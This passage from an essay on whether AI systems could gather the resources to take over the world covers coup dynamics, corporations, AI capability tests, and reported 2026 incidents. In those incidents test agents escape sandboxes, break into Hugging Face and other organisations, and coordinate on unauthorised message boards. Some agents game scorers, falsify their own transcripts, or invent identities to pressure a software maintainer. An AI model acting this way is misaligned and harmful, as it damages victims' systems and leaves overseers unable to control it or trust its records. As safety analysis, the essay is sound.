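The national IQ data behind such claims are poor. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, originally had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries, and they estimated the other 104 from neighbouring countries. Many results came from small, unrepresentative samples, and the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues argued that the choice of samples made African averages much too low. Jones also uses international school tests, which are better, but rich countries can afford better schools, food and health care, all of which raise scores. Nobody can therefore be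 sure how much of the link exists because ability makes countries richer. The arithmetic of the 20 steps doesn't depend on these data.

An AI that can be copied may be more like a nation than a person. Someone with one very capable AI system can run thousands of equally capable copies, whereas a human organisation has to hire whoever is available. The copies could divide a plan among themselves, check each other's steps and share what they learned. If they all had the same goal, they would also have less reason to cheat one another than human employees have. But they would share the same blind spots, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest, and they would be poor judges of each other's mistakes.

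The size of the group matters too. Grace thinks AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Each copy of an AI needs computing hardware, so the AI's resources limit how much thinking it can do. Someone who owns the hardware can also set most of the copies to other work.

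### Who commands the tanks

A human group can collapse because its members stop obeying, which might not happen in a group of identical AI copies. A ruler controls an army's tanks only as long as officers pass on orders and crews carry them out, and a coup is an attempt to break or take over that chain of command.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied how soldiers choose sides in a coup, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot. He can rarely decide the result alone, so his opinion of the government makes little difference to which side is safer. If joining a failed coup would be as bad for him as opposing a successful one, he should join whenever he thinks the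 coup has more than a 50% chance of succeeding.

All the other officers are making the same guess about one another, so the same coup can succeed or fail depending on which outcome everyone expects. Singh finds a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to make victory look inevitable. A public broadcast can do this better than private messages, because each officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

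One of his cases is the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, and other senior officials tried to remove the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded one of the largest armies in the world, and they ordered soldiers and elite KGB units into the streets. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, went to its parliament building and climbed onto a disabled tank in front of CNN's cameras. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup*, the troops refused to fire on the crowd or disperse it, and the plotters gave up by 21 August.

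The troops' expectations about who would win may not fully explain what they did. Sebestyen (2026) argues in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* that the army's refusal to fire on protesters guaranteed the coup's failure. Some soldiers may refuse such an order because they don't want to kill their neighbours, whoever seems to be winning.

Human control of the tanks therefore depends partly on what thousands of soldiers expect of one another. An AI might change those expectations without winning anyone's sympathy, for example by forging orders or by convincing each unit that the others had already changed sides. This would be hard from outside. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza models decisive influence as coming from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, with numbers alone adding nothing. An AI without arms, command or such closeness would probably need an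 insider's help. Officers who learned that a machine was behind the coup might also expect everyone else to refuse to join, which would give them good reason to refuse too.

*Coups and regimes*, citing Powell and Thyne, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. But countries in the data averaged only about one attempt every 25 years, and Capozza argues that plotters act only when their prospects justify the risk of hanging. As with wars, the success rate is therefore not the chance that a randomly chosen plotter, or an AI, would succeed.

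### Why corporations haven't taken over

Corporations already get thousands of people to work towards one goal. Grace tests the whole argument for AI takeover by replacing "AI" with "corporation". A corporation pursues goals, can do things far beyond any one person, and seeks money and influence, and nobody knows how to match its goals exactly to human values. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take control of the future from humanity. Corporations cause real problems, but most people don't expect them to take over. Grace concludes that anyone making the argument for AI risk must identify some relevant difference between AI systems and corporations.

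The history of the East India Company is a little less reassuring than her comparison. The company, a British trading corporation, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and went on to rule much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. The British government took over its territories in 1858. So a corporation can conquer a society, although in this case a more powerful state was able to take control away from it.

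Grace suggests three differences from AI that might explain why corporations don't destroy the world: they are made of humans who can rein them in, they aren't smart enough, and they aren't coherent enough. The humans are probably the most important restraint. Employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police, and directors and shareholders need food and air too. An AI would face a similar restraint as long as it depended on human workers.

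Corporations are also less intelligent than their size suggests. A large company can do far more work than any person, but someone still has to think of each idea, and its rivals can hire people who are just as clever. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Adding more people helps much less with finding one very good move than with building a thousand cars. An AI that was better than the best human at finding such moves would have an advantage no corporation has had.

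Institutions are not fully coherent, because their departments fight over budgets and their managers look after their own careers. Copies of an AI might work together better, but no one can be sure they would keep the same goal.

Corporations also restrain one another, and governments can fine them or break them up. These checks could work on AI systems too, provided that no system or alliance of systems gets far ahead of the rest. Grace adds that an AI's owners would normally receive the money it earned, which would leave it poorer than any corporation. That would change if people let AI systems run companies on their own. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would have no human employees to refuse its orders, but it would still have a bank account and could legally own property.

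## Tests of whether AI systems can gain access, money and help

An AI that people put in charge of a company would start with the company's money and equipment, but one that started with nothing would have to convert its intelligence into access, money and help. Researchers have tested existing models on the main ways of doing this: breaking into computers, running copies of themselves, earning money, getting people to help and directing robots. Every test is easier than real life in some ways and harder in others.

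### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

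In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

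Another range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to the resource argument because it includes an *industrial control system*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and grid switches. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on such a system. Mythos Preview failed in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that a model can now reach the computers that run machinery, at least in a simulation.

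These networks were easy targets. AISI put vulnerabilities in them, gave the models access at the start and had nobody defending them. The models also weren't penalized for setting off alarms, though an alarm might end an attack on a real company. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. However, AISI capped the amount of text a model could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. An attempt of that size cost only about $85 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could easily afford longer attempts.

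### A harder network

AISI then built Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It follows many security practices that experts recommend, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber test in all 12 attempts. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The test network had taken five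 months to design, build and secure.

GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to completing The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports, but it got nowhere near a reliable attack on Zero Energy. A company that had tested its defences only against Sol would have had good reason to feel safe, yet the next generation of models would have broken in every time.

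The models received the goal of gaining administrative control of the research division's Windows computers, but no instructions for reaching it. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism" has little force here, because the experiments the models needed were on a computer network, where they take little time and need no laboratory.

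AISI again made some things easier than life. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- Some of Windows' own protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
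- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords.

The task was also harder because the models had no internet access and no human partner, and the simulated company had no employees to trick and no neglected old machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he said the result gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

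The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found almost no progress in evasion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Evasion may matter more for a takeover than skill at breaking in, because an AI trying to gain power would have to stay hidden while it was weak. It would gain very little from breaking into a network if the owner noticed and shut it out on the first day.

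AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. A model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't thereby have twice as many computers, so these doublings of skill are different from the doublings of resources in the catch-up formula.

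### Running copies

A program that can break into computers might use them to run copies of itself. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-copying into four tasks: getting money and computers, getting the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, could rent computers from cloud companies and steal weights that had only simple protection. It struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running for long.

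Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Both figures are success rates for component skills. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four jobs and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it could try each job twice, that would rise to about 50%. The model's chance of completing all four therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices the first failure.

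AISI was cautious about what models could do outside the tests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI had seen the skills linked to autonomy only under tightly controlled conditions and that no model had used them spontaneously. Many of the tasks used imitation services, and nobody was looking for the copies. A real cloud company can close an account when a payment fails or a customer behaves oddly, and a copy that loses its server has to start again.

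Some models don't need to do one of the four jobs, stealing their own weights, because developers publish the weights of *open-weight* models for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Each copy would still need a computer powerful enough to run it, and either someone would have to pay for that computer or its owner would have to not notice the model using it.

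### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, began with a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep track of everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude acted as if it had closed the business and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report it to the FBI as theft.

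A longer version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 again started with $500 and finished with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest, such as promising a customer a refund but keeping the money, and proposing to fix prices when it competed with other models. Simulated customers don't sue or warn their friends, so the test probably rewards dishonesty more than a real market would.

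Real customers were much harder to handle. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, let employees talk it into discounts and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Customers enjoyed testing Claude, which made the job harder than running an ordinary office shop. But Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves, and Anthropic supplied the starting money, premises and customers.

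In December 2025, Anthropic described the project's second phase, which used newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers. Weekly losses largely stopped, though employees could still talk the AI shopkeeper into foolish deals. That month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a similar machine in its own newsroom had lost hundreds of dollars after journalists persuaded it to give things away.

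The shopkeeper's gullibility complicates the access argument, in which the AI usually manipulates people. In these shops, people mostly manipulated the AI. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers, and a model trained to drive a hard bargain might do better. An AI with its own plan would still have to deal with people who lie to it, as Adam Elkus argues.

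### Persuading people

Models do better when persuasion is the whole task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The comparison with professionals matters because much earlier work compared AI with ordinary people, who may never have tried to persuade a stranger.

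*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, gives some idea of how AI models persuade people. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, in conversations averaging about nine minutes. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Over a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

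People in a study have already agreed to take part, unlike strangers on the internet, and giving to charity is legal, cheap and respectable. Neither study tested whether an AI could get someone to steal a password or guard a server against the police. But nine minutes is a short time. Con artists often spend months gaining a victim's trust, and an AI could do the same with many people at once.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would do something seriously risky for a persuasive stranger. An AI that talked to ten million people would find 1,000 helpers, which is more than Cortés brought to Mexico. But if one in 1,000 reported the conversation, the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. Talking to more people therefore brings in more helpers but makes it harder to stay hidden. An AI that could guess who was likely to help would need far fewer conversations.

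AI systems may find it easier to pay people for help than to persuade them. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A small payment and a plausible excuse were enough to get the worker's help, but the model was far from acting independently, because a researcher had to operate the web browser for it.

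The AI Village, a project that lets AI models work together in public, ran a more open-ended test in 2025. It gave four models a computer each and 30 days to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. A later group of models organised a gathering in a San Francisco park, and about 23 people came. These results are modest, and some of the donors and guests probably came from the project's online audience.

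### Directing robots

Without human helpers, an AI would need machines to do physical work. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), by Callum Sharrock, Lukas Petersson and colleagues, Andon Labs connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and gave them household jobs in an office. These included finding a package that probably contained butter, noticing that a person had moved, and waiting for that person to take the delivery. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot.

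The robot made the test easier than most physical work. It could already drive and find its way around, so the models only had to choose where to go and what to do. It had no arms, so a person had to put the butter on it. The models were weakest at understanding the space around them and keeping track of what people were doing. But they were general-purpose models that had not been trained for this robot, and the people they were compared with had spent their whole lives moving around rooms.

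In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), people directed the work and Claude helped them. Eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams, and each team spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude was especially useful for connecting the laptops to the robot and its sensors, which is a programming job. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball entirely by itself.

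Butter-Bench compares models with people at controlling a robot, while Project Fetch measures how much a model speeds people up. A takeover without human helpers would require AI systems to control robots themselves, and on Butter-Bench the models did far worse than people. However, both tests date from 2025, and the cyber tests show that results can change a lot in a year.

### Stealing, earning and hiring

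Models have made the most progress with computers, where they can try something, see at once whether it worked and easily try again. Persuasion comes next, at least for small favours. Business is harder because a mistake may not show up for weeks, and by then the money is gone. Models had made the least progress with robots, though both robot tests are from 2025 and newer models might do better. One would expect this ranking if the elasticity of substitution varies from task to task.

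The figures also give a rough idea of whether an AI could earn enough to cover its own running costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. Opus 4.6 made a profit of about $7,500 in a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, which would pay for nearly 700 hours at that rate, or less than two hours a day. On that profit, an AI couldn't afford to run even one copy of Astra full-time, let alone double its resources every few months. But a single vending machine is a small business, and a model that could sell skilled programming would probably earn much more.

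Stealing computing time avoids this problem, and the cyber results suggest that it is currently faster. But the owner of the computers has a reason to look for the thief, whereas a profitable business can grow openly. An AI that was good at breaking into computers but poor at hiding might therefore do better to earn money slowly, even if it could gain more at first by stealing.

For physical work, hiring people looks better than using a robot. In 2025, an AI that needed a package moved could have hired a courier to do the whole job for a few dollars. With Butter-Bench's robot, it would have had at best a 40% chance of success, and a person would still have had to load the robot.

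## What AI agents obtained in the incidents of 2026

In the tests described so far, researchers mostly chose what an AI could access. During 2026, some AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got into real systems that nobody had meant them to access. Nearly all of these agents were being tested, often with their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how ordinary chatbots behave. But the organisations they broke into had real security and didn't know they were part of a test.

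### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The largest incident began as an OpenAI test of AI agents' hacking skill. In July 2026, the company started tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of them reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

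At Hugging Face, AI agents ran commands in 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They went from access to a single server process to administrator rights over groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

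Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI agents. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. This is some evidence for the reply to Dwarkesh Patel that one AI could act as a large, cooperating group.

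The group also grew quickly. An agent posted the first message on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. The group therefore doubled about every seven hours, while Cortés's side took about four months to double. But the agents were recruiting others that OpenAI had already started and was paying to run, so the group could not have grown beyond the number OpenAI launched.

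Wijk and his colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Within hours they could generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them as well. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into another company to get round a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. These agents faced friction of the kind Adam Elkus describes.

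The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand very long transcripts with help from AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators may have some details wrong, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

### Losing access and getting it back

OpenAI had already cut off some of its agents once. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run of the same test gained administrator rights over a shared internal software service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and on 5 July OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet. The people in charge of incident response had not realised how important the message board was.

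Some of what the agents gained also outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. These agents did not need to be told where to look, because they could search the computers they were working on.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed off the parts of the service they had used as message boards. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. But on 29 July it found one more version from the same family, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

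### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, starting in April. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Claude therefore mistook most of the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

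Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of one organisation's data. It recognised that the system was real but continued. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

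The Australian government also failed to notice when, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or established ongoing access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

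OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing billions of old runs, and waited until September to tell the government. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports a total delay of 84 days. OpenAI sent the warning to a public mailbox, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. An agent trying to gain power could have used that time.

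Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The article describes Google as at least the fourth developer to admit such a case, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Smaller organisations can cause such incidents too. In October, an AI hacking tool that a security researcher was testing got into WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the tool took customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. By the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, five days after the first confirmed access, the tool had finished downloading. The researcher came forward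 and said the breach was an accident and he had deleted the data.

### Trying to get money and help

Anthropic's third case includes a rare attempt by an agent to get money. To publish a malicious software package, Mythos 5 needed an email account, which required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy one. All of them failed, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. The package then ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Mythos 5 stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. It did this after failing to get enough money for a phone number, though it had little reason to keep trying once it found a free alternative.

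Agents also tried to get help from people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which AISI deliberately gave seven models access to the live internet. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the task in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

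This was a harder test than the persuasion studies, in which participants were mostly asked for opinions or donations. The agent was trying to get someone to do something harmful, and that person had good reason to be suspicious of strangers offering code. One refusal can't show how often such an approach would fail, and an agent could try it on many projects at once.

A later case involved Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A company called Trajectory Labs tested how agents would handle an impossible task by asking them for the official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist and repeatedly telling them never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website on 20 October. Epoch noticed and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, and in some they claimed to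 be real Epoch employees.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) says that the agents obtained no private data. Trajectory Labs said that the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch hasn't confirmed, and that its built-in safeguards were on. When the company moved the test to a copy of the website, some agents returned to the real one.

The outcomes of these incidents were as follows:

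| Incident | Resource reached | Apparent aim | Time to discovery | Who found it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Servers, administrator rights, private code, credentials | Learn how a test was scored | At most 5 days; 9 days until OpenAI suspected its own agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Many runs ended on 12 July; OpenAI later shut the models down |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Three organisations' systems, credentials, some data | Find a flag | About three months or more for the earliest | Anthropic, in old transcripts | One model stopped itself; Anthropic halted its hacking tests |
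| AISI's tests, July | Online accounts and contact with real people | Solve a hacking challenge | Up to 3 days | AISI's security team | The maintainer refused the code; AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Medicare website, June | Internal files and the ability to create a file | Answer a research question | Nearly 8 weeks | OpenAI, in old runs | No known lasting access |
| WorkOS, October | Customer details and messages | Find security weaknesses | 5 days | A WorkOS employee | The researcher says he deleted the data |
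| Epoch AI, October | No private data | Find answers to a test | Same day | Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November |

None of these reports describes an agent that gained lasting control of money, hardware or physical equipment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came closest to gaining hardware, since they could run commands on the company's servers, but they lost that access within days. Anthropic says that Claude never copied itself out of its test environment, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in mentions no copy of a model running there. The stolen cloud credentials might have let the agents run programs at someone else's expense, but the agents were looking for information about their test.

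### Who could switch the agents off

Agents quickly got into systems whose owners didn't want them there, and that speed is the important fact for the access argument. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. A proponent of the resource argument can answer that the agents never controlled the computers they ran on. OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents once they understood what the agents were doing, and the agents couldn't prevent it.

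Both points are correct, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could end the runs only because the agents were on computers they controlled. The victims could only fix their own defences. WorkOS learned whose tool had broken in when the researcher came forward, and Hugging Face learned whose agents were responsible when OpenAI contacted it. If someone ran an open-weight model on rented computers, the rental company could still switch it off, but only after someone traced the attack to those computers.

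Whether an agent is discovered soon enough also depends on how fast its resources grow, and even a week can be too long. An agent that doubled its resources every month would have grown only eightfold in the three months before Anthropic found its earliest case. That is three doublings, and catching up from a millionth takes 20. An agent that doubled its resources every seven hours would have doubled them 17 times in the five days before WorkOS noticed the intruder, though it would soon have run out of agents to recruit or computers to break into.

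The pauses that followed are evidence that owners can stop their systems and will sometimes accept the disruption. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and that training also halted temporarily. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, after agents had repeatedly got past attempts to confine them. But stopping a test is much less disruptive than switching off a system that customers use every day. OpenAI's two-day pause in early July also shows that pausing achieves little if the owner resumes before understanding the problem.

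### What the record leaves out

The record of incidents is a biased sample because it includes only break-ins that someone noticed and reported. Outsiders have found some that the developers had not made public. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest cases then known, and reports that the agents also tried to hack three public data providers. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on a small German volunteer wiki.

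METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most of these agents left plenty of traces, and nobody knows whether more careful ones have gone unnoticed.

None of the agents in these incidents is known to have sought power. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions of OpenAI's models misaligned with the goals of their tasks, but those agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't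 trying to break things".

Agents that wanted a test score had little reason to build up savings or hide copies of themselves, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that they couldn't. But they collected administrator rights, credentials and accounts merely because these were useful for a test, which shows that an AI can start acquiring resources without wanting power for its own sake.

Some agents at OpenAI also tried to hide what they had done by altering the records of their actions, because they thought the scorer would read them. Wijk and his colleagues found successful alterations, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by reading such transcripts, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, so an agent that could falsify its records more thoroughly might have escaped both reviews.

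## Which physical resources an AI could reach, and which it would still need from people

None of the agents in the incidents of 2026 took control of a pump, a power line or a weapon. Human hackers have stopped pumps and cut power to hundreds of thousands of people, and these attacks are the best guide to what an AI could do to machinery through a network. But many of the most powerful weapons work only if people operate them on site, and most repairs still require people. An AI would need robots to replace these people, so its ability to do without them depends on how fast robots could be built.

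### Equipment that a network can command

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers usually control the pumps, valves and breakers in a modern plant. Operators often connect these computers to the internet so they can check a remote pumping station without driving there. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. More than 40,000 of them were in the United States. Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) uses scans by the security company Bitsight and estimates about 180,000 for 2025. The devices are hard to count because their internet addresses change often.

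Many of these controllers would accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network, because Modbus, their most widely used protocol, has no built-in security. More secure versions exist, but few owners have adopted them, partly because the hardware stays in service for 20 to 30 years. Umbelino also points out that installers tend to set up every site the same way, so an attack that works at one site will probably work at others. This would help an AI that could run many copies of itself.

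The totals exaggerate what an attacker could gain, though. Umbelino's total includes the heating and lighting systems of office buildings as well as substations and water plants. About 70% of the systems that Censys found are on consumer or mobile networks, where a system's address may identify only the phone company. This stops researchers from warning the owners, but it probably also makes a particular pump harder for an attacker to find.

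An attack in Minnesota shows what such access can achieve. On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). One plant, in the small city of Braham, went offline. Staff cut the compromised equipment off from the rest, loaded a saved copy of its software and had the plant running again about an hour and a half later, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Braham's water tower typically holds enough water for two days. In South St. Paul, staff ran the equipment by hand and nobody lost water.

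WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* adds that nine systems in Michigan were attacked but kept supplying safe water. Censys cites a federal warning that attackers at other utilities had changed passwords to lock operators out, which led to long periods of manual operation and boil-water notices.

### What attackers have broken, and for how long

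The best-known attack on a power grid was in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Hackers opened the breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), a US programme on the security of industrial equipment. They had begun preparing as early as May 2014. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports that several people operated the breakers remotely and that the attacks on the three power companies came within 30 minutes of each other.

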